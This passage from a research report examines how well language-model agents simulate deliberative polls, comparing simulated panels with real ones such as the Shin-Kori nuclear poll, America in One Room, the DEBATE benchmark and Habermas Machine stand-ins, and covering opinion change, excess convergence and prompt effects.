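Meta's polls are a larger possible source of evidence, because they put the same questions to people in several countries. But differences between countries would reflect both real differences of opinion and noise. Randomly dividing one poll's discussion groups into two halves and comparing their results could give a cleaner estimate of the noise. The 2021 American climate poll had 104 groups, which would give two halves of 52. Both halves would share the same briefing and experts, so the comparison would miss any variation caused by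 changing them.

Two repeats of a forum could agree closely even if neither represented the public. Fewer than a quarter of the people the Texas utilities first interviewed later attended, and a second poll recruited the same way would attract similar volunteers. Luskin and colleagues did find that attenders and non-attenders differed significantly on only 6% of policy questions, about as many as chance would produce. But agreement between two polls couldn't have shown this, because any bias in who accepts an invitation would affect both.

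### How long do the changes last?

Even in a single forum, participants give different answers depending on when researchers question them. The best evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Researchers have since used its questions to judge chatbots. In the poll, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. There was also a control group of 844. The participants came from a pool of 2,741 people who had completed the first questionnaire, according to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022).

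The immediate changes were large. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's views barely changed.

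The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Democrats also warmed towards Republicans by 13 points out of 100, and Republicans warmed towards Democrats by 14. These changes are far larger than sampling error, so the noise ceiling would not explain a simulator's failure to reproduce them.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups until after the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. The participants' average scores were:

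| Issue area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the change on immigration remained after ten months, and hardly any of the change on the economy. Once Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear, even on health care, which otherwise looks like an exception. Feelings towards the other party drifted back too. The researchers last asked the policy questions in July 2020, ten months after the event, though accounts of the project often describe this as a one-year follow-up. The surveys in October and after the election concentrated on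 voting.

Those later surveys still showed a difference between participants and the control group. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made people more engaged in politics, and that this later affected their votes.

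The voting gap is surprisingly large, given that policy views had mostly returned to where they started. Fishkin and colleagues checked that dropout had not made the two groups less comparable, and a model using participants' original party and opinions did not predict the gap. Their explanation that engagement produced the gap is less certain, because it assumes that no unmeasured trait made people both more engaged and more likely to vote for Biden. Whatever the cause, a simulation that ended with the final questionnaire would miss this effect.

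Opinions may have lasted longer in Corpus Christi. More than a year after the poll there, the utility asked the participants about a plan to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills to pay for a wind farm. They found it acceptable and suggested that the utility might do more. Lehr and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants' opinions had lasted. But this was a new question about a specific and cheap project, and there was no control group, so people who had never attended might have said the same.

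### Which result should a simulator match?

Whether a simulator does better than a forecast of no change can depend on which survey it is tested against. Suppose a simulator exactly reproduced the scores at the end of the Dallas weekend. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would miss those scores by an average of 0.61 points across the five issue areas. Against the scores from ten months later, however, the simulator would be off by an average of 0.47 points and the no-change forecast by only 0.17.

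The final questionnaire is the right target for predicting what a forum will decide, because it is the result the organisers report. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the answers at the end of the weekend can stand as a recommendation even if participants later change their minds. The poll is meant to capture opinion while the issues are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources.

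A government that wants to know whether a policy will still be popular next year needs the later survey. A simulator for that purpose would have to model ten months of ordinary life and politics as well as a weekend of discussion. The choice of survey hardly matters if the goal is to surface arguments.

It is much less clear which survey is closer to idealized reflection. If participants drifted back because they forgot what they had learned, or because a bitter campaign revived old loyalties, the answers from the weekend look like the better guide. But some may have thought of objections that nobody raised in Dallas, or decided that they had been carried away by the company of friendly strangers, which would make their later answers the more considered ones. The average scores fit either explanation, so researchers would need to ask participants why they changed their minds again and check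 whether they still remembered the arguments that had persuaded them.

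## How did a simulated poll compare with the Shin-Kori nuclear poll?

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues simulated the poll with six language models, building the agents from the poll's first-survey records. Five of the six simulated panels started with views clearly different from the real panel's. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel voted to resume it.

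### The real poll

Moon Jae-in promised to cancel the reactors when he ran for president, but construction was already 28.8% complete. After taking office, he suspended the work and said he would follow the decision of a citizens' panel. The organisers telephoned about 20,000 people and chose 500 of those willing to take part, balancing the sample by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 completed the process.

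The participants had about a month to prepare, according to Participedia. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side, watched online lectures and could ask experts questions. In October they met for three days, with four sessions on different aspects of the decision. In each session, the two sides gave presentations, participants talked for an hour in moderated groups of nine or ten, and every group sent one question to each side. Many participants complained that an hour was too short, especially as they spent much of it agreeing on the questions.

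The panel voted 59.5% to 40.5% to resume construction (Jung 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*), and Moon accepted the result. But 53.2% of the participants wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018) suggests in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* that they supported these two reactors because they thought the country could not switch to renewables immediately.

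Jang and colleagues compare their agents with three of the poll's surveys. Their measure is the resume share, the percentage who chose to resume construction among people who chose either side. It hardly moved, but it leaves out everybody who was undecided:

| Real panel | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
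| Start of the three days | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| End of the three days | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

The first two figures in the top row can be calculated from the other two. Among all participants, support for resuming rose by about 21 points and support for halting by about 12. The share for resuming among participants with an opinion stayed flat because the undecided split in nearly the same proportion as those who had already decided.

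*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports how many people changed position during the three days. Of the 362 people who arrived with a position, only 11 switched sides. Of the 109 who arrived undecided, 64 chose to resume, 36 chose to halt, and 9 remained undecided. These counts give slightly different percentages from the table, probably because the organisers weighted the published figures. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, likewise found that most people kept their initial opinions, although they became more sympathetic to the other side. They judged the issue by their values, especially their political ideology.

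A faithful simulation would therefore show very few people switching sides and many undecided people making up their minds, with nearly two thirds of them choosing to resume construction. Nobody knows how much of this change the deliberation caused. Fishkin had written in *Why deliberative polling?* that a control group from the original 20,000 would be desirable, but the 2021 analysis had none, and nationally televised debates may also have influenced participants.

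### Building the simulated panel

For each model, Jang and colleagues drew 498 records from the first survey to match the real panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. The agents therefore represent people like the panel's members, not necessarily the members themselves. Each agent's persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and preferred party but, in the main runs, not their opinion on the reactors.

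The agents first chose between resuming and halting construction. They then read a summary of each side's case, each only about 340 Korean characters long, and chose again. The case for resuming covered the money already spent, the stability of the electricity supply and lower emissions than coal. The case for halting covered earthquakes, nuclear waste and the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres of the site. Finally, the agents deliberated in 83 groups of six, using the same three-round procedure as the researchers' policy debates, with two to four sentences per turn.

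The comparison is less exact because the real surveys let panel members reserve judgment, while the main simulated survey required a choice. Agents playing undecided people therefore count towards the simulated resume share, though the people they play don't count towards the real one. The real undecided later favoured resuming by nearly two to one, so the forced choice probably doesn't explain why so many agents favoured halting.

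### The simulated result

The table shows the resume share at each stage:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | **57.0%** | **59.3%** | **59.2%** |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
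| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

Before the agents read anything, the share who favored resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across models. Only Claude Haiku 5.5's share was close enough to the panel's that sampling error could explain the difference.

The agents were good at predicting which groups were more favourable. Two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points in 21 comparisons, and the models got the direction right in 17 to 21 of them. This is probably because these personas included a political party, and opinion on the reactors was closely tied to politics. But the models' estimates of the level of support in each group were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

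The same six models had done worse on ordinary policy questions, where they missed the Korean public's views by an average of 23 to 31 points. None of them got the direction of group differences right in most comparisons. GPT-6-sol's personas were also far too uniform. Two personas with the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of priorities about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

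After the information stage, the share favoring resuming construction had risen by 2 points in the panel but fallen in five of the six models. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were now within sampling error of the panel, but only by accident, because their shares had started much too high and then fallen while the panel's rose.

The panel's share barely changed during the three days of discussion. In the simulations, it fell by 18 points with GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash, rose by 10 with GPT-4.1-mini, and moved by less than 4 with the other models. The final errors ranged from 10 to 29 points, while a perfect simulator would typically miss a poll of this size by only 2 or 3. A forecast of no change would have been off by 2.2 points, less than any of the simulations.

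The models look a little better if we consider only the change in opinion. If the organisers had added each model's overall change to the panel's real starting share of 57.0%, DeepSeek-V4.1, which ended furthest from the panel, would have predicted 58.9%, almost exactly the right answer. GPT-6-sol would have predicted 54.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 62.9%, both on the right side of 50%. But Claude Haiku 5.5 would have predicted 42.5%, GPT-6-luna 32.5%, and Qwen-3.8-flash 11.0%. Only DeepSeek-V4.1 would have beaten the forecast of no change, and one success among six models on a single question could easily be luck.

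Jang and colleagues also ran a survey that let agents reserve judgment. Before receiving any information, 11% to 67% of agents did so, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% of the panel. After the discussion, 0% to 27% of agents reserved judgment, compared with 3.3% of the panel. Most agents made up their minds, as people did, but a larger share of agents than of the panel decided to halt construction. The total variation distance between the simulated and real three-way splits was 13 to 29 points, whereas two random samples from the same population would differ by about 3.

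Between reading the summaries and the end of the discussion, 14% to 35% of agents switched sides. In the individual records from the 2021 analysis, only 3% of panel members who held a position at both the start and the end of the three days switched. Part of the gap comes from agents playing undecided people, who might well waver when forced to choose. Another part comes from inconsistency, because asking a model the same question again changes between 5% and 30% of its answers.

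### Do the agents influence each other?

Opinions in a simulated discussion can move for reasons that have nothing to do with the other participants. Jang and colleagues tested this with sealed monologues, in which agents never see each other's turns. The table compares the final resume shares in the debates with those in the monologues and in two other conditions, which the following subsections explain:

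| | Debate | Sealed monologue | Position restated | Fictional names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 37.3% |
| GPT-6-luna | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% | 30.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% | 43.2% |

The monologues ended within 9 points of the debates in every model. In four of the six models, the monologues ended closer than the debates to the real panel's 59.2%, so letting the agents talk to each other did not generally make the simulation more accurate.

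The researchers found the same pattern in their debates on environmental and family policy. Between 41% and 50% of agents switched sides in the debates, and 39% to 44% did so in the monologues. An average of 5.7 of the six agents in GPT-6-sol's rooms ended up favouring the environment over economic growth, in both the debates and the monologues. Across all the questions, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half an agent per room for five of the six models.

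These averages understate the effect of the other agents, because influence in opposite directions cancels out. The researchers therefore compared the final vote in each debate with the vote when the same agents spoke alone, and subtracted the difference between two runs of the monologue. The remaining difference was 0.2 to 0.6 agents per room, and it was clearly above zero in five models. For GPT-6-sol it reached 1.2 agents on whether to tackle environmental problems with stronger penalties, the one question that had divided its personas fairly evenly in the initial survey. Most of the other questions were a poor test of persuasion, because nearly all the personas had leaned the same way at the start and the result may have been the same whatever the agents said.

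The similarity between debates and monologues would also be less worrying if discussion made little difference to real people. They may well change their minds by reading a sourcebook and thinking alone, and in the Scottish juries that Thompson and colleagues studied, the information phase moved opinion most. But the evidence from Shin-Kori suggests that discussion did have an effect. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* (2023) found an especially strong link between the small-group discussions and changes of choice. This is a correlation, and people who changed their minds might give the discussion too much credit. To settle the matter, organisers would need participants who study the materials and write down their thoughts but never meet, as in the sealed monologues.

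### Rooms that start on opposite sides

If agents responded to the arguments in the room, a room full of supporters and a room full of opponents should usually end with different positions. GPT-6-sol's rooms did so on only one of seven policy questions. On the other six, they ended on the side that most of the model's personas had chosen in the initial survey. On five of the seven, the Korean public's actual position lay outside the range of the rooms' final positions.

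Some rooms reached a majority for a view that no agent had held at the start. In one test, GPT-6-luna played rooms of six personas who all wanted the government to improve the school curriculum so that parents would spend less on private tuition. After three rounds, all six preferred to expand childcare services. Unstable first answers could partly explain this, since the personas in these rooms were the few who had picked the model's less common answer. But evenly divided rooms stayed close to even when the researchers only repeated the survey question, so something about speaking seems to move the agents.

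Debates sometimes ended away from the model's default opinion. With no persona, GPT-4.1-mini always preferred special housing quotas for newlyweds and families to easier loans. In its debates, about four of the six agents ended up preferring the loans, whichever side the majority had started on. In some exceptions, the starting majority did affect the result. GPT-6-luna's debates on climate technology ended with all six agents supporting renewables if all had started that way, but with only about two supporting renewables if all had started in favor of recycling.

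Other comparisons with people have also found that simulated participants converge too much. Here they reached a common endpoint after only three short rounds, and it usually differed from the public's view, so it gives little support to the hope that long reflection leads everybody to the same conclusion.

### One line in the prompt

In the debates described so far, the researchers never reminded agents of the position they had chosen in the survey, and about half the GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. None switched when the researchers added a line to the first-round prompt telling each agent which side it supported. In the other five models, the same line cut switching from 40–49% to 1–15%. Having each agent open the debate with an argument for its side reduced switching about as much.

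The effect seems to depend on the agent's own words. The private survey normally includes the transcript. When the researchers removed the agent's own turns from it, 14% to 26% of agents did switch with GPT-6-sol, as did 32% to 65% with the other models. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, removing the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the agents are trying to be consistent, persuading themselves by repeating their reasons, or reading the extra line as an instruction. If they are reading it as an instruction, the steadiness would be an artefact, because a model told that its character supports something would just be following that instruction when it continued to support it.

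In the Shin-Kori simulation, the extra line gave each agent the real respondent's answer from the first survey. This cut the average final error from 18 points to 8, but mainly by supplying the models with the right opinions. After reading the summaries, 30% to 49% of the agents given this line were on the opposite side from the respondent's answer, and at least 88% of those ended on the respondent's side.

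The remaining error seems to come largely from the undecided, who made up about 36% of the sample and got no reminder. If every agent with a reminder followed it, only about a fifth to a half of the undecided agents chose to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with nearly two thirds of the real undecided people who made up their minds. Organisers who surveyed a panel beforehand would use the simulation mainly to predict the undecided, and assuming that they would split like everyone else would have been more accurate.

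Reminders and opening arguments also produced the rooms where nobody changed sides but the transcripts still scored well. The AI judges gave these rooms 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for rooms where agents did change sides. They also had more agents who gave reasons for both sides (86%, compared with 61%). Even the sealed monologues, in which agents did not talk to each other, scored slightly higher than the debates on justification, respect and appeals to the common good.

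Some of these scores are also unreliable. GPT-6-sol rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the two outside models gave it 1.95. Two of the researchers scored a sample of turns by hand and agreed reasonably well on respect but hardly at all on justification.

### The same argument from different speakers

Jang and colleagues then tested directly whether it matters who makes an argument. After an agent had read the summaries and chosen a side, they showed it a statement for the other side, taken from a separate simulated debate. They presented the same statement as the agent's own last turn, as the view of an expert on the issue, as the view of another participant, or with no source. The table shows how many agents took the side of the statement:

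| | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

In every model, an argument from another participant moved fewer agents than the same argument with no source. An argument from an expert moved more agents than one from a participant, except with Claude Haiku 5.5, but still fewer than one with no source. It would be strange to trust an argument less because it came from an expert, so a plausible explanation is that agents treat an argument without a source as part of their instructions or their own thinking, while any label marks it as somebody else's opinion. The high numbers for "own last turn" fit this explanation,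 because an agent that is told it has just argued for halting has good reason to infer that it is playing someone who wants to halt.

Jang and colleagues conclude that agents discount what their peers say. They do compared with how they treat an argument with no source, but this doesn't show that agents listen to their peers less than people do, because nobody has run the same test on people. In absolute terms, the agents look easy to persuade. With GPT-6-luna, 57% of agents took another participant's side after a single statement, while only 3% of panel members who held a position switched sides in three days. For models where the share of agents switching was nearer 10%, much of the movement could be inconsistency between runs.

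### Did the models already know the result?

The poll was big news in 2017, so the models' training data may have included its outcome. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, without a persona, all six gave the correct outcome, that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Yet all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, so the agents were evidently not just reproducing an outcome from the training data.

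To see whether this knowledge affected the simulation indirectly, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant. They renamed the reactors Garam 1 and 2, removed the date and replaced the nearby place names. No model's final share came more than 2 points closer to the real panel's. Three moved further away, and GPT-6-luna's error grew from 14 points to 41.

So the models' recall of the result does not explain the mismatch, but it may have made some of the simulations look more accurate than they were. Before the agents read any information, replacing the real names with fictional ones lowered the share who favored resuming construction by 14 to 26 points in four of the models. The share fell from 70% to 43% with GPT-6-luna and from 51% to 34% with Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only model whose starting share was close to the panel's, and with fictional names it was 23 points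 below the panel's. The real name may have led the models to draw on the outcome, but it may also have led them to draw on legitimate information that Koreans had in 2017, such as the local jobs at stake. In that case, removing the name made the test unfair.

The disguised summaries still mentioned Fukushima, the earthquake in Gyeongju and the exact percentage of construction completed, so a model could have recognised the case. Only a poll held after the models were trained would rule out leakage completely.

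### Which findings could better simulations overturn?

The agents had three short rounds, while the panel had three days with experts and moderators, so a fuller simulation could well move opinion in a different direction. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* links the experts' debates in the real poll to choosing to resume and the televised debates to choosing to halt, and the agents had neither kind of debate. The summaries may also have influenced the direction, because Claude Haiku 5.5's agents made their whole shift towards halting after reading them and before anybody spoke. Researchers could easily give the agents the full sourcebook, or test whether different summaries produce a different result.

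It would also help to ask the agents about nuclear power in general. The panel approved these two reactors but preferred less nuclear power in future. The agents may have treated the question about the reactors as a vote on nuclear power itself, especially since one summary included a warning that two more reactors would commit the country to nuclear power for 60 years. If so, more detailed materials might help them separate the two questions, as the panel did.

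Richer personas might improve the starting views. Five facts about a person aren't enough to reliably predict their opinion on the reactors, but a simulator can still get the total right if its mistakes cancel out. If 57% of every kind of person supported resuming, about 57% of the agents of each kind should too. A model that always gives the most likely answer would put all of them on the same side. The researchers tried to reduce this problem on the policy questions by sampling the answers more randomly, but the average error stayed at 31 points. Invented life stories made no difference on those questions either, but an interview with the actual respondent would contain much more relevant information.

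Jang and colleagues had no individual records from the later surveys, so they could compare only the totals at each stage. They describe those records as unreleased, but the 2021 analysis used individual answers from the start and end of the three days. With those records, researchers could check whether the simulated people who made up their minds were similar to the real people who did, and whether they chose the same side. This could reveal further errors, or successes that the totals don't show, but the simulation's final shares would still be wrong.

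The most important limitation may be that the models ran with reasoning turned off, so they had to answer immediately, although current models can write out private reasoning first. Several of the six are also their makers' smaller, cheaper models. With reasoning, an agent could consider what a retired farmer who supports a conservative party would worry about, and whether another participant's argument addresses that worry. This might overturn the results on sealed monologues, reminders and source labels, which all depend on how an agent handles the text it is given. It might also make the agents more consistent between runs. But an agent that reasons might also work out the policy the model rates best and drift further from its persona. Agreement among the six models doesn't show which is more likely, because they all ran without reasoning.

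A better model is less likely to overturn the finding about transcripts, because transcript scores would still not be evidence of persuasion. Control runs would also still be needed. Even if newer agents do respond to each other, researchers could establish this only by comparing them with agents that can't.

The poll result is the hardest to generalise because it concerns one question in one country. All six models were tested on that same question, so they could all fail for a reason specific to it, such as the wording of the summaries. If all six had matched the panel, that result would have been just as hard to generalise.

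## What do other comparisons with human discussion show?

The Shin-Kori poll tested simulated deliberators on one question. Other comparisons cover far more groups and topics, but their discussions are much shorter and mostly lack briefing materials, moderators and experts. The most informative ones give every real participant a simulated counterpart, so researchers can check whether each simulated group changed as the real one did. In these studies, simulated groups often agree more than real groups, although in some they agree less. Training a model on human discussions removes much of the excess agreement, at least in short conversations.

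### How DEBATE pairs agents with people

DEBATE, the benchmark that Chuang and colleagues built, contains discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements. The researchers took most of these from international surveys and kept the ones that divide Americans. The statements concern policy, morals, facts or faith, such as whether incomes should be more equal, whether euthanasia can be justified, or whether angels are real.

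A session lasts 25 to 30 minutes. Participants first rate their agreement with the statement privately, from 1 to 6, and explain their rating. They then meet the other three members one at a time. At each meeting, both people write a short public post and chat by text for four minutes. Afterwards, everybody privately rates the statement again. This is a very limited form of deliberation because the four never talk together. But researchers know exactly what each participant had seen before writing each message, which would be hard to reconstruct for a weekend-long forum.

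Chuang and colleagues give each agent one participant's demographics, first rating, reasons and first post, then test it in two settings. In next message prediction, the agent sees the real conversation so far and writes only that participant's next message. An out-of-character message doesn't affect later ones, because each test starts from the real conversation. In full dynamics simulation, the agents respond to each other after the first posts, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

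Errors were consistently larger in full dynamics simulation. This is also the relevant setting for predicting a forum that has not happened yet, because there is no real transcript to return to. All the DEBATE results below come from this setting.

### Do simulated groups agree too much?

Real groups hardly converged. In the main set of test groups, the standard deviation of members' private ratings fell by about 0.10 points on average. When three small models without special training simulated the same groups, it fell by 0.34 to 0.58 points. Many people who began at 1 or 6 stayed there, while too many agents moved towards the middle.

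One participant thought that news organisations reported badly on government leaders because they were biased and owned by billionaires, and was still saying so in the third round. An agent built on the untrained Llama-3.1-8B model instead changed its stated view and finished at 6, in full agreement that news organisations do a good job.

The agents' average opinion could also move in the opposite direction from people's. In a subset of 39 groups, people's private ratings fell by 0.36 points on average, while the untrained agents' ratings rose by 0.14.

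Chuang and colleagues suggest that agents respond too strongly to whoever they are talking to. People tended to move towards their first partner's position, and agents did so more strongly. This finding seems to conflict with the Shin-Kori study, in which Jang and colleagues found that agents ended with much the same positions whether or not they could see each other's turns.

Drift towards a middle position could explain both results. An agent that starts at 1 nearly always has partners higher on the scale, so if it moves towards the middle for any reason, it will seem to be following them. A sealed monologue would separate drift from the partners' influence, but Chuang and colleagues did not include one in their checks on the cause. They found that GPT-4o-mini's agents converged about twice as much when the prompt left out their first opinion and first post. This fits Jang and colleagues'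 finding that agents switch sides much less when the prompt includes a reminder of their position.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, ran a version of the simulation with the other agents' messages hidden. The task was a well-known logic puzzle in which four cards each show a letter or a number, and people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The right choice is every vowel and every odd number. Shao took 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle by text chat and gave each participant's original answer to an agent. The agents all ran on the same DeepSeek model, which was tested in two modes, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

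Among the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51% of the real groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups without reasoning and 96% of those with reasoning. Across all 100 groups, hiding the other agents' messages cut the rate of full agreement from 87% to 31% without reasoning, so the agents clearly influenced each other in this case. With reasoning, the rate fell only from 100% to 91%, because most agents solved the puzzle alone.

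The size of the gap between people and agents depends on how researchers count silent participants. About a fifth of the real participants never posted anything, compared with 0.2% of agents. Of the 100 real groups, 24% agreed if a silent person's last recorded selection counts as a final answer, and 57% agreed if silent people are left out. Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results, which is a weakness, but a second method that used only the answers people submitted gave almost identical gaps.

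The Shin-Kori study did not settle whether reasoning would keep agents closer to their personas or draw them towards the model's own answer. On Shao's puzzle, reasoning drew them towards the model's answer. Only 17% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion, compared with 35% of agents that did not reason, and the share of reasoning agents with the right answer rose from 11% to 85%.

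The agents could agree without finding the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still reached full agreement, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. A developer who assumed that simulated participants had found the best answer because they agreed would often have been wrong here.

Instructions helped only partly. For agents without reasoning, being told to stay in their roles cut full agreement from 99% to 82%. Repeating each agent's original answer on every turn as well did not help further, with full agreement at 86%. In Jang and colleagues' debates, by contrast, a single reminder stopped nearly all switching. Perhaps agents keep a political position more readily than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

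### When simulated groups agree too little

Policy questions often have no provably right answer, so Shao's puzzle may be a poor guide to them. Shao also simulated a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents held on to their opinions more than the students did. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 students in five groups.

DelibSim, the benchmark that uses questions from real citizens' assemblies, gives larger-scale evidence. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that deliberation brought real participants' views closer together but moved the agents' views further apart. This may be because the agents' views started out close together, leaving less room to converge.

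The size and even the direction of the error seem to depend on the question, the prompt and how far apart the agents' views are at the start. A developer therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that it always exaggerates agreement by a fixed amount.

### Training on human discussions

Leike's proposal was to train a model on recordings of people deliberating, and DEBATE offers a small test of that idea. Chuang and colleagues trained three models to write what each participant had actually written next. They tested the trained models on new groups that discussed familiar topics, and separately on 32 topics that were absent from training. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of each group's private ratings, so a more negative number means more convergence:

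| | New groups, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Real groups** | **−0.10** | **−0.08** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | −0.34 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | −0.48 | −0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | −0.22 | −0.20 |

Training removed most of the excess convergence in every case. On familiar topics, the trained Llama and Qwen groups converged slightly less than people. The models did less well on new topics, where Llama's groups came close to the real ones, but Mistral's still converged about 2.5 times as much as people and Qwen's nearly four times as much. The results on new topics matter more to a developer who wants to simulate deliberation on questions no forum has discussed.

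The pattern is similar in the public posts, except that on new topics the untrained Llama agents' posts converged about as much as people's did, so training had no excess convergence to remove.

During training, Chuang and colleagues saved several versions of each model and kept the one that best predicted messages from the test set. This made the test slightly easier than it should have been, though choosing among a handful of versions probably made little difference.

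After training, the models still made large errors about individual people and groups. On average, an agent's change in private rating differed from the real person's by 0.9 to 1.25 points on the six-point scale, compared with about 1.3 to 1.8 before training. The simulated change in a single group's standard deviation was off by 0.56 to 0.72 points on average, several times the average change in the real groups. The trained models got the typical amount of convergence roughly right but did not predict which groups would converge.

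Some of this error is unavoidable. When one person in a group of four changes their mind, the group's spread changes a lot, and nobody has measured how much the same four people would vary if they could repeat the conversation. Without that noise ceiling, it is hard to tell how much the error could be reduced.

The DeGroot model is a simple formula that makes a useful comparison. It moves each person's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards another person's. Chuang and colleagues fitted this fraction to the training groups, and the best value for private ratings was only about 8% per round, which is close to predicting that nobody changes their mind. The formula still predicted changes in each group's spread well. A developer who only wants to forecast opinions should therefore check that a language model beats the formula. The formula can't write arguments, so it can't replace a language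 model for a developer who wants to surface them.

All three models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might need less training to imitate people. But Shao's results are a reason not to assume so, because reasoning made those agents better at the original puzzle but worse at imitating the groups.

### Standing in for absent members

A model could stand in for one member who can't attend a forum, rather than simulate the whole forum. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, using data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps a divided group write a statement its members can endorse.

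In these sessions, three to five people in the United Kingdom each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. The system drafts a group statement, each person writes a critique of the draft, and the system revises it. The participants never see each other's opinions or critiques, so they influence each other only through the statement.

The Habermas Machine contains a small simulation of the group. It writes many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner through a simulated election (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). Participants in the original experiments also ranked candidate statements themselves, so researchers can check the predicted rankings against real ones.

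Jarrett and colleagues went further and simulated the critiques. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 1,332 group discussions and tested them on 330 others with different people and questions. Each model received a participant's real opinion and the draft statement, then wrote a critique that the participant might have written.

A good stand-in need not copy the person's words, they argue. Requiring the same words is too strict, because differences in style may not affect the result. It can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow as the process continues. They therefore judge a stand-in by the outcome:

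representation gap = largest difference between participants' expected satisfaction with the real group's outcome and with the simulated group's outcome

The gap is the largest difference across all the decision procedures under consideration and all the ways of scoring satisfaction. If it is zero, replacing the real participants with stand-ins would leave everybody just as satisfied with the result, even if the stand-ins wrote quite different critiques.

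The estimated satisfaction with the revised statement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the critiques, but little or not at all when trained models wrote them, even if the trained models replaced every member of the group. This is promising, but the satisfaction scores came from another model, and the participants never judged the simulated group's statements. Jarrett and colleagues say human judgments would be the most solid test.

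The experiment also covers only one decision procedure, and that procedure can hide a stand-in's errors. When the researchers replaced one person's critique, the quality of the stand-in made little difference to the revised statement, probably because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlying critiques. If a procedure ignored all critiques, every stand-in would look perfect. A bad stand-in for a lone dissenter would be especially hard to detect, though the dissenter may be the person whose absence matters most.

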